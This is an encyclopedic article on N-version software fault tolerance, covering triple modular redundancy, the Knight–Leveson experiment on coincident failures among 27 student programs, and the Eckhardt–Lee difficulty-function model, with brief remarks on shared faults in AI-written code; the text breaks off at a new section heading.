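# N-version programming and shared faults among human and AI programmers

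## What N-version programming is and why it was expected to work

N-version programming is a method of getting correct results from a computer system whose software contains mistakes. Several people or teams work separately to write N programs from the same specification. The system runs all N programs on the same input and chooses the output by vote or comparison. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed the method in 1977 and 1978, and engineers have since used it, or closely related methods, in railway signalling, nuclear reactor protection and aircraft flight control. Its value depends on the expectation that programmers who work separately will seldom make mistakes in the same place. Experiments in the 1980s cast doubt on that expectation for human programmers. Language models now write programs too, and the doubt may apply more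 strongly to them because their training data overlap.

### From three identical units to three different programs

The idea of N-version programming came from hardware. Electronic parts break at random moments, so engineers install more of them than the job needs. In triple modular redundancy, three identical units perform the same calculation, and a device called a voter passes on the value that at least two of them share. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, by Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), is the classic analysis of the scheme. It allows for imperfect voting circuits and compares its calculations with simulations of component failures, run on an IBM 704. NASA used the scheme in the logic section of the Saturn 5 rocket's onboard computer, where three identical copies of each module received the same inputs, so that two copies could outvote a third in which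 a component had burned out.

This works because a part that burns out in one unit is unlikely to burn out in another at the same moment. But if an engineer makes a mistake in designing the adding circuit, all three units produce the same wrong sum, and the voter passes it on. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are design mistakes. In *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, a survey for NASA, Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984) concluded that running duplicates of a program and comparing them cannot reveal a software fault, since every duplicate gives the same result. To protect against design mistakes, somebody has to design each copy separately.

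People had applied that rule to arithmetic long before electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traced it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" (then people with pen and paper), preferably using different methods. Charles Babbage wrote in 1837 that a complicated formula could be put on two sets of cards, arranged in two distinct ways, and that if the results agreed "we may then be quite secure" of them.

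Avizienis began the UCLA work in early 1975, under the name "redundant programming". He and Chen defined N-version programming as the independent generation of two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification. "Independent" meant that the programmers did not interact over the work. Each team was also to use its own algorithms, programming language and tools where practical. Chen and Avizienis based the method on a conjecture, for which they gave no derivation, that separate efforts would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions.

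The programs must share a specification that states what to compute, the points at which the system will compare results, the form of the data at those points, and what happens if no majority emerges. It must also set an allowed margin for numerical results, because two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digits. Avizienis wanted the specification to state what each program must do without hinting at how, since such hints steer the teams toward the same solution. He warned that omissions and ambiguities in the specification were likely to lead otherwise independent teams to make related faults.

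### Faults, failures and coincidences

A version is one of the programs written separately to the same specification. A fault is a mistake in the program text, and a failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson counted as a fault any piece of program text that makes its version fail when that text is executed on some test case. A program with a fault can run for years without failing if no input reaches the faulty lines.

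A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whatever the cause. A common fault is the same or an equivalent mistake in more than one version. Common faults can cause coincident failures, but they are not the only cause. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reported that many of the faults behind coincident failures in their programs looked unrelated and sometimes lay in quite different parts of the code. Counting common faults therefore does not show how often a vote will give the wrong result.

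Checking whether an output is correct requires an oracle, a trusted source of the right answer. The oracle may be a person who works out the answer by hand, or an extra program that has had far more testing than the versions. A voter is not an oracle because it only compares the versions with one another. If two of three versions give the same wrong answer, the voter rejects the right answer from the third.

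*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) points out that the conjecture can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, teams working apart produce different faults, which makes coincident failures less likely. In the strong sense, versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not change the chance that another fails on it. The chance of both failing is then the product of their separate chances. The weak sense gives a reason to expect some benefit from voting, but an engineer can calculate that benefit from the failure rates of the single versions only if the strong sense holds.

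### Voting to keep running, comparing to stop safely

Engineers use separate versions for two purposes, which Powell, Arlat and colleagues call availability and safety in *Tolerance of Design Faults*. For availability, three or more versions run and the system uses the majority output, so the service continues when one version fails. An aircraft needs something like this because its control surfaces must keep moving.

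Two versions are enough when the system has a safe state to fall back on. If their outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the system can stop without determining which. LM Ericsson and the Swedish State Railways applied this principle to a computer-controlled interlocking, which keeps points and signals from being set for conflicting train movements. Andersson and Hagelin's *Computer Controlled Interlocking System* described it in 1981, when it was already in use around Gothenburg and Malmö. Two teams wrote the two programs, and if the results differed, the signals turned red, which delayed trains but did not endanger them. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 airliner likewise disconnected itself when its two programs gave different results.

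In practice, pairs of programs came first. When Slivinski and colleagues surveyed the field in 1983 and 1984, they found that several industries ran two dissimilar programs in fail-safe equipment, but only one complete N-version system was in operation.

### What independence would buy

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a given input with probability *p*, that the failures are independent, and that the voter never breaks. The triple, meaning the three versions with their majority vote, fails when at least two versions fail. A particular pair fails while the remaining version succeeds with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs, which gives 3*p*²(1 − *p*). All three fail with probability *p*³. The sum is

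3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.001 this comes to 0.000002998, so the triple fails on about three inputs in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single version, an improvement of more than 300-fold. The calculation counts any two failures as a failure of the triple, even when the two wrong outputs differ and the voter finds no majority, because the system still lacks a correct output.

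| One version fails with probability | Triple fails with probability | Improvement | Both versions of a pair fail with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.6-fold | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 34-fold | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002998 | 334-fold | 0.000001 |

The gain is small for poor versions and grows as the versions improve. At *p* = 0.5 the triple is as bad as a single version, and above that it is worse. Hardware designers knew of the same limit in their own field, where triplicating unreliable components does not make a reliable machine.

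A pair is safer than a triple but stops more often. With *p* = 0.001, both versions in a pair fail on one input in a million, and the failure is dangerous only if their wrong outputs match. For small *p*, a triple is about three times as likely as a pair to let a double failure through. However, the pair stops on about two inputs in a thousand, twice as often as a single version would fail. Bishop found the same ratio between triples and pairs when he applied the algebra to whole programs. If nine versions in ten contain no faults, 97% of triples have a fault-free majority and 99% of pairs are safe.

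The expected improvement depends on multiplying the versions' separate failure probabilities, and a small departure from independence can greatly reduce it. Take the versions with *p* = 0.001 again, and suppose two of them share a fault that causes 1% of each one's failures and always makes both fail together. That fault alone makes the vote fail on ten inputs in a million, compared with three in a million from all the independent coincidences. The improvement drops from over 300-fold to less than 80-fold. Testing each version alone would not reveal the problem, because its failure rate has not changed.

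### The savings that advocates expected

Taken at face value, the arithmetic suggested that combining several less reliable versions could work better than writing one program carefully. Three versions that each fail once in a hundred inputs would together fail about three times in ten thousand, while a single version that fails once in a thousand would fail ten times. Advocates drew that conclusion. In 1984, Avizienis wrote that by combining versions which had not gone through verification and validation "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability", a passage Knight and Leveson later quoted against him. Savings on checking the program would offset the extra cost of writing it several times. One suggestion that year was even to use mail-order software from hobbyist programmers, written without elaborate development procedures.

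N-version programming was also expected to make testing cheaper by removing the need for an oracle, a source of correct outputs to check against. Working out the correct output for thousands of test inputs is slow and expensive, especially for software that controls machinery in real time. Several groups, including designers of reactor safety systems, argued that testers could instead run two versions on a great many inputs, investigate the cases where the outputs differed, and accept the rest as correct. This is a cheap way to find faults that only one version contains, but if both versions share a fault and give the same wrong output, that output is accepted as correct.

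In two of the early experiments that Knight and Leveson reviewed, the experimenters assumed that versions would fail independently. They treated agreement between two versions as proof of correctness and did not check the outputs separately, so they could not have detected cases where both versions produced the same wrong output.

### Warnings before 1985

Evidence against the conjecture had been accumulating since the first trials at UCLA. In 1977, students there wrote programs to estimate temperatures across a region, using three prescribed algorithms. Chen and Avizienis took the four best, added three of their own, formed twelve triples and ran 32 tests on each, for 384 cases in all. According to Slivinski and colleagues, one version failed in 71 cases, two failed in 18 and all three failed in 5. Voting therefore could not help in about a quarter of the cases with any failure. If the versions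 had failed independently at the same average rate, two or more would have failed in about 12 cases, rather than the 23 observed. This comparison is rough because the twelve triples reused the same seven programs.

A German team at Karlsruhe wrote three versions of a reactor trip program, in three languages, from one specification. The program shuts a reactor down when its measurements leave the safe range. The team found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. By Bishop's account, 18 faults remained after acceptance testing, and 10 of those were specification faults. Testing had therefore removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. In 10 cases, two of the three versions had the same fault. Ordinary testing removed most slips by individual programmers but few of the mistakes they were most likely to share.

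John Kelly and Avizienis tried to reduce shared faults by varying the specification. They had 18 versions of an airport scheduling program written from three specifications, one in English, one in a semi-formal design language and one in a formal algebraic notation. They still found 21 related faults. The specifications were less varied than they appear, since one person wrote all three. The effect on reliability is less certain than the count of related faults, because the published accounts conflict. Slivinski and colleagues' figures put the failure rate of a triple at 2.5%, whereas Knight and Leveson put it at 20%.

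Common faults also appeared in working systems. Engineers at the Halden reactor project in Norway wrote a reactor shutdown program twice, to two designs and in two languages, and practical tests revealed a fault common to both. J. R. Taylor, who reported the Halden case in 1981, also reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. Some engineers who built such systems also had doubts. Pierre Zuber of Westinghouse, which had supplied dual programs for train protection on the São Paulo metro, told Slivinski and colleagues that independent versions were hard to produce because a real-time system leaves few ways to reach a result. Ray Gilbert of Atomic Energy of Canada preferred one simple, thoroughly tested version to relying on people to program differently.

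These warnings left open how much N-version programming improved reliability, because a system with one common fault may still be far more reliable than a single version. Taylor's "about half" is the share of systems with at least one such fault, not their failure rate. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the earlier experiments could support a statistically valid conclusion for or against independence, because none had been designed to test it. Slivinski and colleagues, who knew of the UCLA results and the Halden fault, concluded in September 1984 that the technology was ready for new systems. By then Knight and Leveson were running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently.

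## The Knight–Leveson experiment, 1984–1990

John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people who work separately on the same hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, for example at the boundary between one case and the next. They tested this in an experiment with students at both universities as the programmers. They presented the results at a conference in 1985 and published them in full in January 1986. Readers can also use the published tables to calculate how much voting would have helped.

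### The launch interceptor task

The students wrote part of an imaginary anti-missile system, a procedure that takes radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in an experiment with three versions and had found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before handing it out.

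The input is a list of 2 to 100 points on a plane and a set of limits on length, angle, area and so on. The procedure first checks 15 geometric conditions. One holds if two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, and another if three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Others concern the angle at the middle one of three points, the area of the triangle they form, or the distance of a point from a line. Five of the 15 repeat earlier tests on points separated by a fixed number of others in the list, and three more require one group of points to exceed a lower limit and another group to fall below an upper one. Several conditions therefore use the same geometry, and a programmer who gets it wrong can get all of them wrong.

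The procedure then combines the conditions. For each pair of conditions, a 15-by-15 table in the input specifies whether both must hold, one is enough, or the pair does not matter. The procedure uses this table to fill in a second 15-by-15 table of true and false values. Other inputs specify which rows of the second table count, and the interceptor launches only if every entry in those rows is true.

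Knight and Leveson checked 241 values on each input: the 225 entries of the second table, a list of 15 true or false values, and the launch decision. A version failed if any value was wrong or the program crashed, for instance by trying to take the square root of a negative number. A version could reach the right launch decision and still fail because of a wrong intermediate value, so the failure rates do not measure how often versions got the launch decision wrong.

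### Twenty-seven programmers

Nine of the students were at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Of the 26 who returned background questionnaires, 14 were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had worked with computers for only a few months outside their studies, though two had more than five years' experience. On average they spent about five hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 testing and correcting it.

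The experimenters explained the purpose of N-version programming to the students and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Students could use any reference book, and the experimenters expected some to consult mathematicians, since two companies working separately might also use the same sources. Students sent questions about the specification by email, to prevent accidental hints in conversation, and the experimenters shared an answer with everyone only if the question had revealed a general flaw.

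All 27 programmers wrote in Pascal, using the compiler at their own university. Whenever their programs compared two real numbers, they had to use a supplied function that compared only the six most significant digits. The function was meant to keep harmless rounding differences from counting as failures, which had been a problem in the Research Triangle Institute's experiment.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, and Knight and Leveson generated a new set for every program. A single shared set would have removed the same faults from all the versions and might have made them look more independent than they were. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) adds that very few programs failed this test, and that those that did usually had only one fault.

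Passing 200 tests is weak evidence that a program has no rare failures. The worst of the 27 versions later failed on almost 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a one in seven chance of passing 200 random tests. A program that fails on one input in a thousand passes them about four times out of five.

### The million inputs

The oracle was a twenty-eighth program, called the gold program. The Research Triangle Institute had written it in Fortran and run it on several million test cases. It was translated into Pascal for the new experiment, and a group at Virginia then reviewed the translation line by line. Between May and September 1984, the experimenters ran the gold program and the 27 versions on a million random inputs, using 15 computers at Virginia and at NASA's Langley Research Center.

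The random inputs followed what Boeing engineers considered a realistic pattern of use, and each one represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would amount to about twenty years of operation.

The programs were reliable. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The mean failure rate was 702 per million inputs. Most of the students had underestimated the reliability of their own programs. Twenty-one of them guessed between 75% and 100%, with a median of 95%, but every version succeeded on more than 99% of inputs.

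The versions varied widely around the mean. Version 22 had 9,656 failures, just over half of the experiment's total, while the median version had 97.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on 119. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

### The test of independence

Even independent versions would sometimes fail on the same input, so Knight and Leveson had to calculate how many of these coincidences to expect. They assumed that each version had its own probability of failing, the same on every input, and estimated it from that version's count of failures. The estimate for version 22 was 0.009656.

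Call these probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is the product of the separate probabilities of success:

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability that exactly one version fails comes from taking each version in turn, replacing its probability of success in that product with its probability of failure, and adding up the results:

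*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more versions fail:

*P*more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

The failure counts that Knight and Leveson printed give *P*₀ = 0.98117, *P*₁ = 0.01871 and *P*more = 0.000127. Independent versions would therefore have produced about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. The experiment produced 1,255, almost ten times as many. The table compares the expected and observed figures. The expected figures, and the observed figures for no failure and for exactly one, are calculated from the printed data.

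| Versions failing on an input | Inputs expected if independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | 0.5 | 704 |

The difference is largest in the bottom row. If the versions had failed independently, three or more would probably never have failed on the same input, but the students' versions did so on 704 inputs. More inputs than expected also caused no failures, because the failures were concentrated on fewer inputs.

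To test whether luck could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson treated the number of coincidences as a binomial variable, like the number of heads in a million tosses of a very unfair coin. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × *P*more × (1 − *P*more), or about 11.3. The statistic *z* measures how many standard deviations the observed count lies above the expected one:

*z* = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100.

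Knight and Leveson reported 100.51, while their failure counts give 100.2. The difference does not matter, because any value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

With a million inputs, the test was so sensitive that about 154 coincidences would have led it to reject independence, even though versions with so few would have been nearly independent for practical purposes. The size of *z* therefore establishes that the versions were dependent, but not how much the dependence matters. The tenfold excess of coincidences is a better measure of that, and the effect on a vote is the best of the three.

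### Who failed together

One possible explanation was that students at the same university had taken the same courses and picked up the same habits. Knight and Leveson rejected it because every common fault they had examined involved versions from both universities. Calculations from their table of joint failures between Virginia and Irvine also show that pairing versions from different universities reduced the dependence only a little. Pairs from different universities failed together on about 11 inputs per million on average, compared with 15 for pairs from the same university. Given the failure rates of the versions involved, that is 30 times the number expected under independence for the mixed pairs and 40 times for the others.

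Joint failures were concentrated in certain pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected if the two failed independently. Version 7 failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions, 12 and 14, each failed on all 71. Version 6 failed on 1,149 inputs but shared at most 15 of those failures with any one Irvine version. Two versions picked at random might therefore share almost no failures, or one might be useless as a check on the other, and it would be impossible to tell which from their individual failure rates.

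Experience did not prevent coincident failures either. According to Knight and Leveson, an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

### What a vote would have gained

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper was about independence and did not report how well sets of versions would have performed, but its counts of coincident failures are enough to calculate the average exactly. Twenty-seven versions form 351 pairs. An input on which exactly two versions fail causes one joint failure of a pair, an input on which three fail causes three, and so on up to 28 for an input on which eight fail. These add up to 4,550 joint failures, or 13 per million inputs for the average pair.

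The same method works for the 2,925 triples. When two versions fail on an input, the 25 triples that contain both also fail. When three versions fail, 73 triples fail, and when eight fail, 588 do. These triple failures total 107,324 across all inputs, or 37 per million inputs for the average triple. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson gave a rounded figure of 0.00004, which agrees.

| System | Failures per million inputs, from the data | Failures per million if independent |
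|---|---|---|
| Single version (mean) | 702 | 702 |
| Pair, both versions failing | 13 | 0.36 |
| Triple, at least two versions failing | 37 | 1.1 |

All the figures in the table are calculated from the printed data. Voting cut the mean failure rate about 19-fold, a substantial gain. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut it about 640-fold, so an engineer who relied on the independence formula would have underestimated the triple's failure rate by a factor of about 34.

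How much voting helps depends on what the triples are compared with. Version 22 accounts for half of the single-version mean, and voting is very good at suppressing one bad version that mostly fails alone. The average triple is less than three times better than the median version, which had 97 failures. Eight of the 27 single versions failed on fewer than 37 inputs and so beat the average triple, but the acceptance test could not have identified them because all 27 had passed it. Voting protected against an unlucky choice of version but required writing two more programs.

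A pair of versions that stops when its outputs differ would have gained more. In the average pair, at least one version fails on about 1,390 inputs per million, but both fail on only 13, so at most 13 failures per million would have been dangerous.

### Cosines and straight lines

After the runs, the experimenters traced each failure to the program text that caused it and found 45 faults. If a student had made the same mistake in two similar conditions, the experimenters counted two faults. The number of faults in a version was a poor predictor of how often it would fail. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer typed *y*[*i*] instead of *y*[*j*], so a calculation used the wrong coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures.

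In a preliminary count, about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson described two of these shared faults in detail.

The first concerns several conditions that require the program to compare the angle formed by three points with a limit. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the two angles instead. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, since between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. Rounded to six digits, the angles 180° and 179.97° differ but their cosines, −1 and about −0.99999986, are the same, so the supplied comparison function would treat the angles as different and the cosines as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions but, surprisingly, made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

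The other fault is a missed case in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by picking one point and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero, with the other two on the same side, or 180 degrees, with them on opposite sides. More than one programmer tested only for zero. This oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the rest of each program used the result differently. All 37 inputs that made the second version fail also made the first fail, so in this case the common fault did produce common failures.

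Knight and Leveson blamed the common faults on the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, and held that none came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. Douglas Hoover and Daryl McCullough disagreed in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994), a report from Odyssey Research Associates (ORA). They had tried to prove that another program for the same task, written by students at Syracuse University, was correct. They found that the specification did not deal adequately with points that almost coincide, where a tiny rounding error can change an angle completely.

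They also questioned using the gold program as the oracle. A true-or-false answer that depends on real numbers can flip because of rounding, so two correct programs may disagree in borderline cases. If the gold program used one reasonable formula and several versions used another, those versions would appear to fail together without being wrong. Their example was the cosine comparison. A program usually has to calculate the cosine first, and Hoover and McCullough saw no reason why converting it to an angle should be more accurate. They proposed running the gold program several times with small random changes to the numbers it compares, and accepting any answer it gave.

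The objection is reasonable for the cosine fault, so there may have been fewer genuine failures than the experiment counted. It does not apply to the forgotten straight-line case or the mistyped coordinate, which are wrong by any standard. Hoover and McCullough did not examine the 27 versions, so their report does not estimate how many of the 1,255 coincidences were borderline disagreements.

### Different mistakes, same inputs

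Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) published a fuller study of the faults, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They traced each version's failures to its program text and found two ways that versions failed together. In some cases programmers had made equivalent mistakes, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the mistakes looked quite different, yet the versions failed on many of the same inputs.

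The second finding had puzzled the experimenters. They attributed it to certain special inputs that cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once. Whether a program fails on a particular input depends on the whole calculation it carries out. For example, one programmer may have mishandled coinciding radar points when measuring an angle, and another when calculating an area. The two faulty passages would look unrelated, but both versions would fail when two points coincide.

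The experimenters' method of generating inputs probably made such special cases more frequent. Knight (1987) reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* that they used coordinates from −40 to 40, rounded to the nearest tenth. Rounded points coincide, or fall exactly in line, far more often than unrounded ones. With Paul Ammann, Knight also mapped the inputs that trigger particular faults, by varying two coordinates over a grid and holding the rest fixed. The failing inputs formed solid patches. The program always failed inside a patch, but testing close to it did not reveal the fault. The patches differed enormously in size. A grid with steps of 0.2 showed the patch for one fault, while another fault needed steps of a millionth.

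Another mistake that has since turned up repeatedly in this task is using the wrong circle to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Two of the conditions depend on whether they fit, and a third includes the same test. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. If the triangle they form has no angle above 90 degrees, that circle is the triangle's circumcircle, which passes through all three corners. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is too big. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle a radius of 13. A program that always uses the circumcircle will report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8, although they do.

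Hoover and McCullough found this mistake in the Syracuse program, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports it in several programs written by AI. It is not among the faults that Knight and Leveson described in 1986, so it is unclear whether any of their 27 programmers made it.

Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults that cause common failures. If the difficulty lies in the problem and its special cases, programmers will face it whatever tools they use. The experiment could not test this conclusion because all 27 students wrote in Pascal from the same specification.

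### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level and concluded that the versions did not fail independently for this particular problem. They stressed that the result depended on the application and that they did not know whether it would extend to other programs. The versions were 327 to 1,004 lines long, so the researchers thought the result applied to small, critical parts of a large system and not to the duplication of a whole one.

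The practical advice exists in two wordings. In the manuscript, the result suggests that engineers should delay using N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives "until further evidence is available". In the journal text, as Knight and Leveson quoted it four years later, this advice applies only if someone has calculated the system's reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. The journal wording therefore warns against that calculation more than against N-version programming.

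Knight and Leveson wrote that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence theory predicts, and that more versions might make up the difference if engineers used a model that allowed for coincident failures. They did not conclude that N-version programming does not work or that nobody should use it, and they did not compare voting with other ways of spending the same money, such as more testing of a single program. In 1990 they added that N-version programming would not be their first choice for increasing reliability and safety, and that nobody should rely on it for extremely high reliability.

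They were less certain why so many faults were common to several versions. One possibility was that some parts of any problem are harder and lead different programmers to the same mistakes. Another was that programmers also make many individual slips, but compilers and ordinary tests catch most of these, so mainly the common misconceptions remain. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment could not separate them because the data left out the faults that students had corrected before handing in their programs.

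Knight and Leveson thought it unwise to rely on chance to make programs different. Hardware designers look for ways that several units could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than trusting separately produced designs to be free of common weaknesses. Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers might need a similar technique, though they did not expect it to be simple.

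## Why separately written programs fail together: the probability models of 1985–1991

Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions failed together far more often than independence allows, but they could not say why. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already proposed an answer in a NASA report of January 1985, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They proved that even if programmers never communicate or copy from one another, their programs will fail together if programs fail more often on some inputs than on others.

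### The difficulty function

The model covers all the programs that people might write to one specification, of which a real project produces only a few. For an input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on *x*. Eckhardt and Lee called *θ* the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function. An input is difficult if many programs fail on it for any reason, such as subtle mathematics, a case the specification does not cover, or a fault that ordinary tests miss. If every team follows the same mistake in the specification, *θ* equals 1 on the inputs that the mistake affects.

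*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the idea with four possible programs and five possible inputs. Two of the programs fail on the third input. A development team has a 20% chance of writing one of them and a 40% chance of writing the other, so the difficulty of that input, *θ*, is 0.6. If the team changes its working methods, its chances of writing each program change, and the difficulty of every input may change too.

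Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed pattern of use, each unrelated to the last. This assumption suits a reactor protection system, which may go months between emergencies, better than it suits a program that steers an aircraft, where readings come in quick succession and the program stores earlier values. Littlewood and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole sequence of readings as one input. Bishop and Pullen (1988), in *PODS revisited*, studied faults in reactor protection programs and doubted that software in general has a constant probability of failure.

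### Independent writing, dependent failures

*E* is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use. A randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input with probability *E*[*θ*].

Now draw two versions separately. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability *θ*(*x*). Because the draws are separate, both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives

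*P*(both fail) = *E*[*θ*²].

The variance of *θ* is the average of (*θ* − *E*[*θ*])², and it measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Multiplying out the square gives Var(*θ*) = *E*[*θ*²] − *E*[*θ*]², and therefore

*P*(both fail) = *E*[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *E*[*θ*]² alone. The variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if *θ* is the same on every input that can occur. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes two versions fail together more often, on average, than if their failures were independent.

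Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Given that one version has failed, another fails with probability *E*[*θ*²]/*E*[*θ*]. In the Knight–Leveson data this is about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% for a random version on a random input.

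Researchers cannot tell from an excess of coincident failures whether the inputs were hard for everyone or only for programmers with a particular training. For this reason, some later studies of language models adjust for the difficulty of each question.

### The cost of uneven difficulty

Suppose *θ* is 0.1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on all the others. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Both versions of a pair fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if they failed independently.

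For a triple, the formula 3*p*² − 2*p*³ still gives the probability of failure on each input, with *θ*(*x*) in place of *p*. On the difficult inputs it gives 0.028, so the triple fails with probability 0.01 × 0.028 = 0.00028 overall, compared with 0.000003 under independence. Voting therefore reduces the failure probability of a single version by a factor of 3.6, whereas under independence the factor would be more than 300. Independent versions that each failed on one input in ten would also improve by a factor of 3.6, because all the failures here occur on inputs where each version has a one in ten chance of failing.

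The table keeps the failure rate of a single version at 1,000 per million inputs and varies only how the failures are concentrated.

| Difficulty (zero on all other inputs) | Both versions of a pair fail, per million | Triple fails, per million | Improvement from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every input | 1 | 3 | 334-fold |
| 0.01 on one input in 10 | 10 | 30 | 34-fold |
| 0.1 on one input in 100 | 100 | 280 | 3.6-fold |
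| 0.5 on one input in 500 | 500 | 1,000 | None |

An engineer who knew only the average failure rate of single versions could not tell which row applied. Eckhardt and Lee also warned against taking a low failure rate as a sign of independence. Very good programs can be strongly dependent if their rare failures all fall on the same few inputs.

Unreliable programs can fail almost independently of each other. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, give the difficulty function for about 3,000 first releases of a simple program from an archive of mathematical problems. It ranged only from 0.10 to 0.23. By their formula for the least favourable mix of inputs, the average pair would fail together only about 17% more often than if their failures were independent. But on any given input at least one version in ten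 failed, so these programs would be too unreliable for a safety system.

Bishop and Strigini also use a simple upper limit on the probability that both versions fail, equal to the highest difficulty multiplied by the failure probability of one version. The limit holds because *θ*² is never more than *θ* multiplied by its highest value. If no input causes more than 4% of versions to fail, a pair fails together at most 4% as often as a single version fails.

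### Adding more versions

Eckhardt and Lee applied the same reasoning to any odd number of versions. As an example, they assumed that every version succeeds on 98.98% of inputs and that between 1% and 10% of versions fail on each of the others. They had no data to estimate a real difficulty function, but thought this general shape was reasonable to expect. A single version then fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five versions reduces that rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts more than a hundred-thousandfold. To get below one failure in a billion, the system would need 17 versions instead of the five that the formula predicts.

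Adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs where more than half of all versions fail. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of such inputs, plus half the share of inputs on which exactly half of all versions fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples this limit is five failures per million, and no number of versions gives a lower rate. In another, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises towards its limit beyond that. They also described a case, which they thought highly unlikely, where voting is worse than using a single version because 60% of versions fail on certain inputs and none fail elsewhere.

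Majority voting among three independent components helps whenever each fails less than half the time, but for software, an average failure rate below one half does not guarantee that voting helps. Eckhardt and Lee proved that it helps on average if *θ* is no higher than 0.5 on any input. It can also help when *θ* exceeds 0.5 on some inputs, provided there are enough easier inputs to compensate.

### Two methods with different difficulties

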